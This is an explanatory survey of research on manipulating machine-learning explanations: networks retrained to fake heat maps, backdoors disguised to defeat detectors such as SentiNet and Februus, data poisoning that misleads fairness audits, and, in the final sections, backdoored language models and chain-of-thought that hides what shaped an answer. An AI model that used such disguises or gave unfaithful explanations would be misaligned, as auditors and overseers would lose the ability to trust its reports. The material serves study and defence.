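The proof shows that a function defined on the surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen slopes at right angles to the surface. Since g and g′ agree everywhere on the surface, their slopes along it must also agree, which fixes d directions. In the other D − d directions, the developer can match the target exactly. Each fixed direction contributes a squared error of at most 1 and the others contribute nothing, so the average over all D directions is at most d/D.

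In the two-column table, d/D is ½, and the developer can choose only pairs of attributions that add up to 1. For FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, Anders and colleagues found that 30 dimensions were enough to describe the pictures close to any given picture. Each picture has 784 pixels, so the bound is 30/784, or about 0.04.

The theorem covers the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of LRP. It doesn't provide a way to find g′ or establish whether a network of a given size can represent it, so the researchers also retrained networks to keep their outputs while showing the number 42 as the heat map for every image. The resulting heat maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, and a single retrained network produced false heat maps under the input gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Accuracy fell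 by at most 0.24 percentage points on FashionMNIST and on handwritten digits. The paper's summary gives a change of about 0.2% for all the experiments, but its table shows losses of 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.

Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish two requirements that a manipulated model might have to meet. It must either be about as accurate as the original, though it may make different mistakes, or give the same answers as the original, right or wrong. Heo and colleagues aimed for the first and Anders and colleagues for the second. A model that meets the second requirement would also go unnoticed by a customer who compares the two models' answers one by one.

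### Keeping the part of the gradient that training determines

The proof also suggests a remedy. The model's behaviour on real data fixes only the slopes along the surface, so an analyst can keep only that part of the gradient. If P is the projection onto the directions along the surface at x, the new explanation is P∇g(x). This explanation is the same for any two models that agree on the region of real data.

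In the two-column table, real rows lie on the line x₁ = x₃. Every point (1 − λ, λ), including (1, 0) and (0, 1), has the same projection onto this line, (½, ½). For the bank, the original and altered models both get 0.9 for gender, about 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes, so gender is again by far the most important feature.

P is hard to find. For the digits and clothes, Anders and colleagues took the training images most similar to the one they were explaining and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. On CIFAR-10 even the nearest images were too different for this, so the researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. They then used the directions in which the rebuilt image changes when the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They described the same step for ImageNet as computationally demanding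 and challenging.

After projection, the heat maps of the original and retrained networks looked much alike, and they were less noisy than ordinary ones. Anders and colleagues then trained networks to falsify the projected maps directly. These maps were far harder to falsify than ordinary ones, even when the researchers more than doubled the weight of the false heat map in the loss. If P were exact and retraining left the outputs unchanged, the projected maps could not change, so the remaining changes probably came from errors in the estimate of P and small differences between the networks' outputs.

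The projection has a similar drawback to realistic Shapley values. Since f and f′ both get (½, ½), an analyst can't tell which column the model uses. If x₁ is race and x₃ is a district code that matches it perfectly, she learns that at least one of them matters, but not whether the model uses race itself.

### Is either explanation false?

Both gradients in the two-column table are correct. The gradient of f is (1, 0) because f depends only on x₁, and the gradient of f′ is (0, 1) because f′ depends only on x₃. But if x₁ is race and x₃ is the district code, f′ still rejects the same people as f. A regulator would therefore be wrong to conclude from the zero for race that f′ treats the groups alike.

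The altered bank model is a clearer case of deception. It still uses gender, which has the same effect on every applicant as before, while the income and tax terms almost entirely cancel. The gradient correctly shows the effect of changing one column alone, but it doesn't faithfully explain any real decision, because the features it ranks highest had almost no influence on the outcome.

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, altered VGG-16 so that Grad-CAM showed a smiley face for every photograph. They added a feature map containing the smiley to a late layer, and subtracted a constant further on to cancel the map's effect on the output. Grad-CAM gave this map a huge weight because the output would change a lot if the map changed, although the map never does. The network's accuracy was 71.59% before and after the alteration.

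Apart from rounding errors, the original and altered networks give the same output for every possible image, realistic or not. Viering and colleagues cite an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two such networks to get the same explanation. Grad-CAM violates this axiom. By this standard, at least one of the heat maps must be wrong, and the smiley obviously is. The axiom doesn't apply to f and f′, because their outputs differ whenever x₁ and x₃ do.

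Nobody can read from a formula which pixels Heo and colleagues' networks rely on, so the researchers removed pixels from test images in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's score for the class fell. They used a DenseNet121 that they had retrained so that Grad-CAM's heat maps would no longer highlight the most important pixels. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original heat map, the scores of the original and retrained networks fell almost equally. Removing pixels in the order given by the false heat map did less damage than removing them in random order. So the retrained network still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its new heat map misidentified them.

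Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, reject this kind of test for judging how well a heat map withstands retraining, because it measures the response to altered pixels, and these attacks preserve predictions only on natural images. Heo and colleagues used the test to find out whether the network's reasoning had changed, and the objection doesn't undermine that use. But a developer who expected the test could probably train the network to give misleading results, as with the test that covers part of a scan.

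### Backdoors with a false explanation

A heat map that shows a smiley or a picture frame for every image would make any analyst suspicious. Viering and colleagues therefore also made a network whose heat maps looked normal unless the photograph contained a sticker. The heat maps then highlighted the sticker, although it played no part in the classification. The original and altered networks both had an accuracy of 69.0% on images with stickers. But anyone who looked at the altered network's architecture could have found the added parts.

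*Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) achieves this by changing only the weights, and changes the label as well. (An early version appeared in 2022 as *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*.) Let x be an ordinary image with the correct label y, and x_T the same image with the trigger. The original network's heat map is h(x). For the backdoored network, the label is F′ and the heat map h′. On ordinary images the attacker always wants F′(x) = y and h′(x) ≈ h(x). On images with the trigger, the attacker has one of three goals:

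| Goal | Label | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the explanation ("fooling") | F′(x_T) = y | h′(x_T) ≈ r, a map the attacker chose |
| Change both, to draw attention elsewhere ("red herring") | F′(x_T) = t, the attacker's label | h′(x_T) ≈ r |
| Change the label and keep the old explanation ("full disguise") | F′(x_T) = t | h′(x_T) ≈ h(x) |

Noppel and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls training. They used a small network, ResNet20, which classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a trigger that covered 1.6% of the image. They attacked the input gradient, Grad-CAM and a relative of LRP that weights the feature maps of a late layer by their relevance. To compare heat maps, they scaled them to the same mean and spread and took the mean squared difference. Identical maps score 0, and unrelated ones about 2. They avoided success rates like those of Heo and colleagues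 because these depend on a subjective threshold.

When the goal was to change only the explanation, the trigger made the heat map show a square. The network still classified 82% to 89% of the triggered images correctly. A single network could also learn four triggers, each producing a different shape.

In the red-herring attacks, the trigger made the network label practically every image "automobile", while the heat map showed a square or a blurry pattern. The pattern was meant to suggest that the explanation method had failed on that image. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 91.5% and 91.9%. Inverting the heat map worked for Grad-CAM and the relative of LRP, but not reliably for the input gradient, whose scattered bright dots are hard to turn into large bright areas.

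Full disguise also succeeded, with at least 99.8% of triggered images getting the attacker's label. Their heat maps differed from those of the clean originals by only 0.11 for Grad-CAM and 0.12 for the method related to LRP. The difference was 0.61 for the input gradient, but the researchers thought those maps looked very similar too.

Disguising a backdoor in this way defeats detectors that use a heat map to locate the trigger, such as SentiNet. The overlap between the region SentiNet cut out and the trigger was 0.71 with an ordinary backdoor and at most 0.01 with a disguised one. Noppel and colleagues then trained a classifier on SentiNet's measurements to tell images with the trigger from those without it. It was right at least 99% of the time for the ordinary backdoor, but at most 65% for the disguised ones, where guessing would give 50%. Another defence, Februus, paints over the highlighted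 region with artificial content. It reduced the ordinary backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised ones still succeeded 99.9% of the time.

### Malware that looks harmless for plausible reasons

Full disguise would make no sense for malware, because an analyst would see the contradiction if a program labelled harmless came with an explanation that listed its malicious features. Noppel and colleagues therefore used a red herring against a network that detects malicious Android apps. Their dataset had 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious, and they tested the network on apps newer than those it was trained on.

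The trigger was a set of ten web addresses in the app's code that don't affect what the app does. The network classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless. The attacker had chosen ten features common in harmless apps, and on average these made up 99.9% of the explanation's ten highest-ranked features, so an analyst checking why the network had passed the app would find ordinary reasons.

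Without the trigger, 88% of the top ten features were the same as before the attack. The F1 score hardly changed (0.679 before and 0.672 after) because the network caught more of the malicious apps (81%, up from 70%) but a smaller share of its alarms were correct (57%, down from 66%).

### Methods the attacker did not target

An analyst could use a second explanation method and hope that the attacker had prepared only for the first. Noppel and colleagues tested this with the trigger that makes the heat map show a square. The table gives the difference between the heat map and the attacker's square, so low numbers mean that the attack worked:

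| Method the analyst uses | Network trained to fool the input gradient | Network trained to fool Grad-CAM | Network trained to fool the relative of LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.12 | 2.32 | 2.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Relative of LRP | 1.61 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The attacks partly carried over between Grad-CAM and the relative of LRP, which both build their heat maps from a late layer, but hardly at all between these and the input gradient. When an attack didn't carry over, the other method's heat map didn't match the attacker's square, but Noppel and colleagues didn't measure whether it was correct.

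On VGG19, Heo and colleagues found that attacks carried over from LRP to Grad-CAM far more often than the reverse. When they swapped the LRP explanations of elephants and fire engines, the Grad-CAM explanations also swapped in 96.5% of cases. When they targeted Grad-CAM, the LRP explanations almost never swapped. They thought attacks carry over because all these methods use gradients in some form, but they couldn't explain the difference between the two directions.

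An attacker can also train against several explanation methods at once. When Noppel and colleagues did this for all three, every heat map came within 0.16 of the target, but accuracy on triggered images fell to 80%. They still consider combining methods a promising defense, because the attacker can't know which ones the analyst will use and covering all of them would take too much computation. Their argument is weaker if most analysts use the same few popular methods.

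### Defences that were tried

Adding noise to the inputs didn't disable the backdoors. The network's accuracy on ordinary images began to fall at a tenth of the noise level needed to weaken the trigger. Heo and colleagues had added noise to the weights instead, but the original and retrained networks reacted too similarly to reveal the manipulation. Adversarial training, which makes labels more robust, didn't prevent the manipulation.

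The results for SmoothGrad, which averages heat maps over noisy copies of the image, are mixed. Heo and colleagues' VGG19 lost around 10 percentage points of top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses) before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false. Noppel and colleagues' backdoor, trained to falsify input-gradient maps, became only slightly less effective when the analyst used SmoothGrad instead. When they trained the backdoor against SmoothGrad, it worked as well as before, and accuracy on ordinary images was still about 90%. One likely reason for the difference is that a backdoor has to falsify only the heat maps of images with the trigger, while Heo and colleagues tried to falsify all of them. Noppel and colleagues also used much smaller images.

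*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) bases a defence against these backdoors on batch normalization, which rescales the signals in a layer using an average and a variance stored during training. An attacker who fine-tunes a network on triggered images can shift these stored values along with the weights.

Piland and colleagues' remedy from 2025 changes what the heat map explains. An image network computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. If every score rises by 5, the probabilities stay the same. Grad-CAM explains a single score, so a developer can add something to all the scores that changes the heat map but not the answer. Piland and colleagues instead explain

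Δ = (score of the class) − (average score of the other classes)

Anything added equally to every score then cancels in Δ. This would remove the manipulation in Viering and colleagues' sticker network, which added the same amount to every class score. The amount was never more than 0.01, but it varied so steeply that its gradient overwhelmed the rest.

Piland and colleagues report that on normal networks the new heat maps match Grad-CAM's, and that they are much harder to falsify by retraining. They also take no longer to compute, at about 50 milliseconds each. But the experiments didn't test whether a developer could falsify the new maps by training against them directly. The method also couldn't have exposed the bank, because with only two possible answers, the bank's sum is already the difference between the scores for approval and rejection, and the added tax term remains in it.

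Another proposal is to avoid post-hoc explanations and use networks designed to be interpretable, such as those that compare parts of an image with typical examples they have learned. *Birds look like cars* (2025) shows that backdoors can mislead people about these networks too. In one experiment, a PIP-Net classified skin lesions with 85% accuracy. One backdoor changed the diagnosis but kept the original explanation, and another also changed the explanation to hide why the diagnosis had switched from benign to malignant. Babadi and Karimipour wrote in May 2026 that the security of explanations for models such as CLIP was still largely unexplored. Their own attack altered the images and did not change the model's weights.

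A developer might falsify heat maps by accident. Some training methods penalize a network when its heat map highlights the background instead of the object, which is meant to stop the network from relying on the background. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this closely resembles the attacks, since both train the network towards a chosen explanation. The network may have learned to ignore the background or only to keep it out of the heat map. The developer could find out by replacing the background and checking whether the network's answers change.

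## Altered rows in a heart disease table: shifting the explanation of a whole model

A partial dependence plot averages a model's outputs over a table of people, so whoever supplies the table can influence the plot without changing the model. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, tried this on models that predict heart disease. They altered a few columns of the patient table to make one model's predictions appear to either rise or fall with age. They could also make the model's use of a patient's sex look harmless or suspicious.

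In this scenario, a developer has a model that should ignore sex but doesn't. An auditor asks for data to compute the plot, and the developer sends her an altered table.

### Partial dependence on four patients

Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.7 to men whose resting blood pressure is above 140, and 0.3 to everyone else. For the partial dependence on sex, the auditor averages the outputs with everyone set to "man", then with everyone set to "woman". Here are three versions of an invented table:

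| Patient | Sex | Blood pressure, original | Some readings lowered | One reading raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Man | 144 | 139 | 144 |
| B | Woman | 142 | 139 | 142 |
| C | Man | 138 | 138 | 141 |
| D | Woman | 141 | 139 | 141 |
| *Average risk, everyone set to "man"* | | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| *Average risk, everyone set to "woman"* | | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the original readings, the average for "man" is (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.7)/4 = 0.6, so the gap between the sexes is 0.3. Lowering three readings by 2 to 5 points closes the gap, and raising one by 3 points widens it to 0.4. The model and the sex column stay the same in both cases.

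The attack works because the effect of sex in the model depends on blood pressure. If the model added a fixed amount for men, changing the blood pressures would move both averages equally and the gap would not change. The sharp threshold at 140 also helps the attacker, who would have to make larger changes if the model's output varied gradually with blood pressure.

An attacker who can alter only a few rows can't move the curve far. If the model's outputs span a range w and the attacker alters a share s of the rows, no point on the curve can move by more than s·w. Lowering three of the four readings reaches this limit, since ¾ × 0.4 = 0.3. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) proves a more general bound, which depends on the distance between the old and new data distributions. The simple limit doesn't help if the attacker changes every row slightly, because s is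 then 1 and the limit is the full range w.

### Seven kinds of model

The real table had 13 columns, five continuous and eight categorical. Baniecki and colleagues altered only continuous columns, and never the one they were explaining. Their main search method needs only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the table, adds random noise, swaps columns between copies and keeps the copies whose curves are closest to the one the attacker wants.

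To compare models, they looked for the alterations that changed the shape of the age curve the most. They reported the mean squared difference between the old and new curves, and its square root gives the typical change in predicted probability:

| Model | Mean squared change, in millionths | Typical change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.004 |
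| Gradient boosting | 77 | 0.009 |
| Nearest neighbours | 133 | 0.012 |
| Support vector machine | 451 | 0.021 |
| Neural network | 501 | 0.022 |
| Decision tree | 798 | 0.028 |

These changes are small, though they could reverse the direction of a nearly flat curve. They also exclude any shift of the whole curve up or down. For sex, the researchers instead altered the table to produce two chosen results from a support vector machine. One altered table gave a partial dependence of about 0.5, which they took to suggest equal treatment of the sexes. The other gave about 0.7, which would suggest unfairness.

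The researchers concluded that explanations of complex models are easier to manipulate, and most of their results fit. With gradient boosting, the mean squared change in the explanation rose from 1 to 321 as the number of trees grew from 10 to 320. For a neural network with three layers of 32 units, adding eight columns of noise raised the change from 41 to 227. But for random forests it fell from 62 with 10 trees to 13 with 320. A forest averages its trees, which probably smooths out the sharp jumps that an attacker needs.

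The alterations were hard to see. To change the age curve, the researchers altered resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate and left ten other columns alone. For sex, they altered three columns. They measured the differences with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The average over the columns was between 0.021 and 0.027. If that average includes the unchanged columns, the average for just the two altered columns in the age example was about six times as large. The researchers assumed that the auditor had no access to the original table, and they didn't study whether she could detect the changes.

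### Choosing genuine rows

An auditor with access to the original records could spot an altered row. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) avoided this risk in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* by using only genuine rows and choosing which ones to give the auditor.

Because a trained model can't run with a column missing, SHAP fills in missing values from reference rows (the background rows of the COMPAS experiment). If we average its attributions over everyone in group A, with group B as the reference, they add up to the gap between the groups:

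Σ Φᵢ = (average output in A) − (average output in B)

where Φᵢ is the average attribution of feature i. An auditor can use this to find out how much of a gap between two groups comes directly from, say, sex.

In the scenario Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone and knows that the groups fare differently. The company says other, legitimate features explain the gap. For privacy reasons, it gives her complete rows for only a sample of each group, and it picks the reference group's sample selectively.

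The model from the four-patient example shows why this works. It gives a man with high blood pressure a risk of 0.7. If the reference is a woman with high blood pressure, the two differ only in sex, so sex gets the whole difference of 0.4. If the reference is a woman with low blood pressure, changing either feature alone leaves the risk at 0.3, while changing both raises it to 0.7, so sex and blood pressure get 0.2 each. A company could therefore halve the attribution to sex by picking women with low blood pressure as references. The model's output is 0.3 for both women, so an auditor could not detect this choice by comparing outputs.

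Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with samples of 200 rows:

| Dataset | Rows | Sensitive feature | Median reduction in its attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 defendants | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing | 41,175 bank customers | Age | About 90% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 people | Gender | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | Share of white residents | About 50% |

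The auditor used two statistical tests to check whether the outputs for the sampled rows looked like a random draw from all the outputs. The tests consistently failed to detect the selection, which the researchers had designed to keep the outputs close to the true distribution. The same tests consistently detected an earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek, which altered the reference rows and could produce rows describing unrealistic people.

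The auditor in this scenario could test only outputs, because the company kept most of the other columns private. If she could also compare the inputs, she might notice an unusual number of women with low blood pressure. The method was designed to hide only one sensitive feature at a time.

### The same model in two hospitals

The reference data affects a partial dependence plot even if everyone is honest. Suppose two hospitals use the model from the four-patient example, and 75% of patients at the first have blood pressure above 140, compared with 10% at the second. The plots show a gap of 0.30 between the sexes at the first hospital and 0.04 at the second. Both plots are correct, but a regulator who saw only the second might conclude that sex hardly matters to the model.

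The two SHAP results for the man are also both correct. The attribution is 0.4 when we explain why his risk is higher than that of a woman with the same blood pressure, and 0.2 when we compare him with a woman whose blood pressure is low. The reference determines which question the explanation answers, so the explanation is hard to interpret without it. The software can also add some randomness, because common tools in the SHAP library use a random 100 rows when the reference table has more than 100, as Laberge and colleagues note.

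### Checking the reference data

If the company publishes the reference rows, others can recompute the explanation and look for errors and impossible patients. This wouldn't have exposed Laberge and colleagues' selection, because their rows were genuine and anyone using them would have got the same misleading attributions. The auditor therefore also needs to control the selection. For example, the company could commit to a numbered list of all its records before the auditor draws numbers at random.

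Recomputing the explanation on an independent sample is a stronger check. In 95% of random samples of 200 patients from the first hospital, the gap would be between about 0.28 and 0.32, so a reported gap of zero would be very suspicious. The new sample has to come from the same population, or the auditor may mistake a real difference between hospitals for fraud.

She can also compare the supplied data with a trusted sample. Comparing one column at a time could reveal that someone lowered the blood pressures, but it would miss changes in the relationships between columns. For example, if the supplier shuffled the blood pressures among the patients, the column's distribution would stay the same, but the number of patients with both high blood pressure and high cholesterol might change.

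If no trusted sample exists, she can still check how fragile the plot is. Baniecki and colleagues recommend using their search as a test and repeating it, because different runs can end in opposite curves. If slight changes to the table bend the curve a lot, she shouldn't rely on the plot.

### Poisoned training data and the explanation of one image

None of these checks would reveal poisoned training data, because the poisoning changes the model itself. In a 2023 survey, Baniecki and Biecek listed five works that falsify an explanation by changing the data used to compute it and only three that do so by poisoning the training data.

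In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, Zhang, Gao and Su (2021) poisoned the training data to change the explanation of one chosen input while keeping its label. They surrounded the input with slightly altered training examples that resembled it and had the same label. The attacker has to know the model, the explanation method and the target input in advance.

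They tested this on 20,580 photographs of dogs and on the medical records of 9,703 older women, with ten targets in each dataset. They attacked the input gradient and CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. For comparison, they also made poison by simply blending the target with training examples that already had the desired kind of explanation. The table shows how much the resulting explanation overlapped with the one the attacker wanted, where 1 is a perfect match:

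| Data and explanation method | Simple blending | Method of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, input gradient | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dogs, CAM | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Medical records, input gradient | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Medical records, CAM | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The attacker therefore had only partial control. If the two highlighted areas are the same size, an overlap of 0.31 means that a little under half of each matched. Zhang and colleagues don't report the overlap before poisoning or the accuracy afterwards. The poison typically made up less than 10% of the training data, but for the dog dataset that could still mean over 1,800 images, apparently to change the explanation of a single photograph. Noppel and Wressnegger considered this method a lot of effort for the few examples it affects.

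### Making a rejected applicant's advice more expensive

A bank can explain a loan rejection by telling the applicant what would have to change for the loan to be approved. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, used poisoned training data to make these recommended changes larger.

Suppose a model gives each applicant the decision the bank made for the most similar past applicant. The bank rejected someone with an income of 20,000 and accepted someone with 30,000, so the boundary is at 25,000. A new applicant with 20,000 would need 5,000 more. Now an attacker adds one record with an income of 25,000 and the label "rejected". The boundary moves to 27,500, and the applicant needs 7,500 more. Artelt and colleagues proved that, for this kind of model, a poisoned record on the boundary always increases the change needed for acceptance.

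They tested the idea with neural networks, random forests and linear support vector machines on three datasets, using four methods of finding the recommended changes. The cost is the sum of the changes over all columns, so it isn't comparable between datasets. These are the ranges of the median increase across the three kinds of model:

| Method (amount of poison) | Credit | Diabetes | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
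| Nearest training example (10%) | 1.1 to 4.9 | 0.6 to 2.3 | 4.3 to 9.8 |
| DiCE, which offers several alternatives (10%) | 1.9 to 7.6 | 0.7 to 2.2 | 6.7 to 9.5 |
| Prototypes, which favour plausible changes (20%) | 0.4 to 8.3 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 9.0 to 14.2 |
| FACE, which finds a path of feasible steps (40%) | −0.9 to 2.4 | −0.2 to 1.6 | 11.2 to 15.2 |

The cost rose in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the other three all involved FACE. Raising the cost took more poison for the two methods that favour plausible changes, so favouring plausibility may offer some protection. The researchers also poisoned records from only one sex or racial group, and the difference in cost between the groups grew in 35 of 36 combinations, though for some methods this took 40% or 50% poison.

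Accuracy fell as the amount of poison grew, which might alert the bank. Two standard programs for finding outliers found a smaller share of the poisoned records than random guessing would have.

The applicant's explanation is faithful here, because the poisoned model would reject someone with an income of 26,000. Recomputing the advice on independent data would confirm it. The bank could find the problem by training a second model on records it trusts and comparing the two models' advice.

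These experiments show that poisoning the training data can change explanations, but the poisoned share was far larger than the 0.00016% that was enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

### When several parties train one model

In federated learning, the server receives only the participants' updates and can't inspect their training examples. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. The malicious participants recoloured their training images but kept the correct labels. For each image, they chose the colours that changed the Grad-CAM heat map most without changing the network's answer. The recolouring was often visible, but only the attackers saw the images.

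The researchers used four image collections, including one for detecting fires. The attack reduced the overlap between the most strongly highlighted regions by up to 35%, while accuracy stayed above 96%. That accuracy is surprisingly high for such small networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so it may not mean ordinary test accuracy. The damage grew roughly in proportion to the share of malicious participants and the number of training rounds, so a server with a few trusted images could compute heat maps for them after each round and watch for a steady drift.

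Some federated systems also combine the participants' explanations, so a participant can lie about an explanation without poisoning any training data. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) calls this attribution poisoning. In the system it proposes, each participant sends a short list of the most important features for each class, and the server takes the median of the reported values for each feature. If four participants report 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04 for a feature and a fifth falsely reports 0.90, the mean is 0.20 but the median is still 0.03. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) shows that participants can also exaggerate how much their data contributed to the model.

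Wasif and colleagues tested this with eight participants and handwritten digits. When the data was split evenly, the attack replaced 12% of the 128 most important features, compared with 23% in the other systems. With an uneven split, it replaced 16%, compared with 23% to 25%. Part of the improvement may come from the random noise their system adds to the lists. A median stops protecting the server once half of the participants lie. The researchers leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

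## When a language model explains its own answers

A language model can explain itself in words, without a separate program to compute a heat map or a Shapley value. It can do so before or after it answers. Suppose M is the model, x the question and y the answer. A model that reasons first writes a text c, then answers with that text in view:

c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

(The sign ~ means that the model generates what is on the left from what follows the bar.) Researchers call c a chain of thought. If someone asks for a justification afterwards, the model writes a text e about an answer that already exists:

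y ~ M(· | x), then e ~ M(· | x, y)

A model writes a justification after its answer, so the justification cannot change the answer as earlier reasoning can. It may still give the real cause, but a model can write a justification for any answer, including one that a backdoor produced.

### Justifying an answer that a trigger caused

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, asked backdoored models to justify their wrong answers. They fine-tuned two open models, LLaMA 3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on clean and poisoned examples. For LLaMA, 500 clean film reviews and 50 poisoned ones were enough to implant a backdoor. The trigger was the word "random" at the end of the text, the sentence "Practice makes better.", or a particular sentence structure. A fourth trigger, the made-up word "BadMagic", made the model comply with harmful requests.

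For each film review, they had the model complete a sentence such as "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because". They used 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs and collected five explanations for each. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then scored the explanations from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on five qualities. These are the LLaMA results, with two of the five qualities:

| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Relevance, clean | Relevance, triggered | Coherence, clean | Coherence, triggered |
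|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word | 97% | 95% | 4.48 | 2.01 | 4.06 | 1.90 |
| Film reviews, sentence | 96% | 97% | 4.52 | 2.25 | 4.05 | 2.18 |
| Film reviews, structure | 90% | 95% | 4.17 | 2.55 | 3.77 | 2.19 |
| Tweets, word | 85% | 96% | 3.91 | 1.88 | 3.57 | 1.86 |
| Tweets, sentence | 98% | 100% | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| Harmful requests, word | 41% | 87% | 3.07 | 2.03 | 3.33 | 2.53 |

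Clarity, completeness and conciseness fell too, and human raters reached a similar conclusion. Ge and colleagues also compared the five explanations of each input with one another. The explanations for triggered inputs were less consistent, and the difference was statistically significant for all the models that classified text.

In one example, a review calls a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". Without a trigger, the model labelled the review negative, and its explanations cited the words "bleak" and "desperate". With the trigger "##" added, the model labelled it positive, and its explanations varied. According to one, the words were negative but the tone suggested an impactful, thought-provoking film. Another described "unflinchingly" as positive, and a third described "##" as having a neutral or positive connotation.

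Only the third explanation identifies the symbol as the cause, although it is wrong about how the symbol works. The symbol changes the label because of the poisoned examples, regardless of its connotation. The explanations mentioned the trigger in about 17% of the triggered cases. The third explanation is probably the least sensible of the three as an argument, but it is the most useful to an auditor. A quality score can therefore rank an unfaithful explanation above a more faithful one.

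### Where the label comes from inside the model

Ge and colleagues also examined LLaMA's internal activity on film reviews with the trigger "random". The model processes text in 32 layers. A tool called the tuned lens translates the activity of any layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had to answer at that point. The researchers summarised the last ten layers with

MED = (1/10)·Σ i·Pᵢ

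where i is the number of the layer and Pᵢ is the highest probability that the lens gives to any word in the label's position. They call this the "mean emergence depth", which is confusing because a high score means that the model settled on a word early. If Pᵢ were 1 in all of layers 23 to 32, the score would be 27.5. If it were 1 in the last two layers and 0 before that, the score would be only 6.3. Clean reviews scored significantly higher, and the researchers concluded that the label for a triggered review emerges only in the last few layers.

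They then measured where the model directed its attention while it wrote the justification. If A(review) is the average attention to each token of the input and A(new) the average attention to each token the model has just written, the ratio is

A(review) / (A(review) + A(new))

This ratio was lower for triggered reviews, so the model attended relatively less to the review and more to its own preceding words. These measurements suggest why the justifications were poor. The label probably didn't come from the usual processing of the review, and the model then generated a justification to fit it. But attention to a word doesn't prove that the word influenced the output, and the researchers didn't test whether altering the late layers would disable the backdoor. In Khilar's experiment, a trigger still worked after the weights that had revealed it were removed, so an internal sign of a backdoor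 isn't necessarily its mechanism.

### Why a weak explanation is only a clue

In a small detection test, GPT-4o distinguished explanations of clean inputs from those of triggered inputs with 97.5% accuracy after seeing five examples. A simple classifier using the lens's probabilities from every layer reached 98.8%. These figures don't mean that weak explanations can be used to detect backdoors.

The triggered inputs mostly had wrong labels, while the clean ones mostly had right labels. It is hard to give a good reason why a bleak, desperate film review is positive, with or without a backdoor. Asking an ordinary model to justify the same wrong labels could separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the wrong label, but the main comparison doesn't include this control. The low scores may therefore mostly indicate wrong answers, and an ordinary model's mistake would look equally suspicious.

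Triggers are also rare in practice. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger and the better detector erred on 1.2% of both clean and triggered inputs, it would raise about 120 false alarms for each trigger it caught. An auditor who has only clean inputs faces the same problem as with heat maps, because the backdoored models explained those inputs fairly well.

An attacker could also train the model to give plausible justifications for its false answers. Ge and colleagues changed only the answers when they planted their backdoors, so the models had to generate their own justifications. Noppel and colleagues trained backdoored image models to produce a false label and a false heat map together, and poisoned text examples that include a plausible justification might similarly teach a language model to give both. These justifications would be easiest to write for ambiguous inputs, where either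 answer is defensible.

### Worked examples that always answer "A"

Someone who can't poison a model's training can still teach it a false pattern through the prompt. Prompts often contain a few worked examples showing the model what to do. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in these examples so that the right answer was always "A". In another version, the prompt suggested a particular answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning task.

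The models often followed the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answer. Across the two versions, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting these wrong answers, and only one mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. The models wrote the explanations before answering, so they were reasoning in the sense of the first formula, even though they read like excuses.

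Both models are long obsolete, but newer ones also fail to mention what influenced their answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) contains the closest successor to the "always A" test. Zaman and Srivastava put black squares beside the right answers in the worked examples and, in the actual question, beside a randomly picked answer that the model had not originally chosen. They also pointed to such an answer with a hidden tag, or with a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. They used three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and counted only cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. The reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of these cases, and in nearly all of them when the hint was the squares or the tag.

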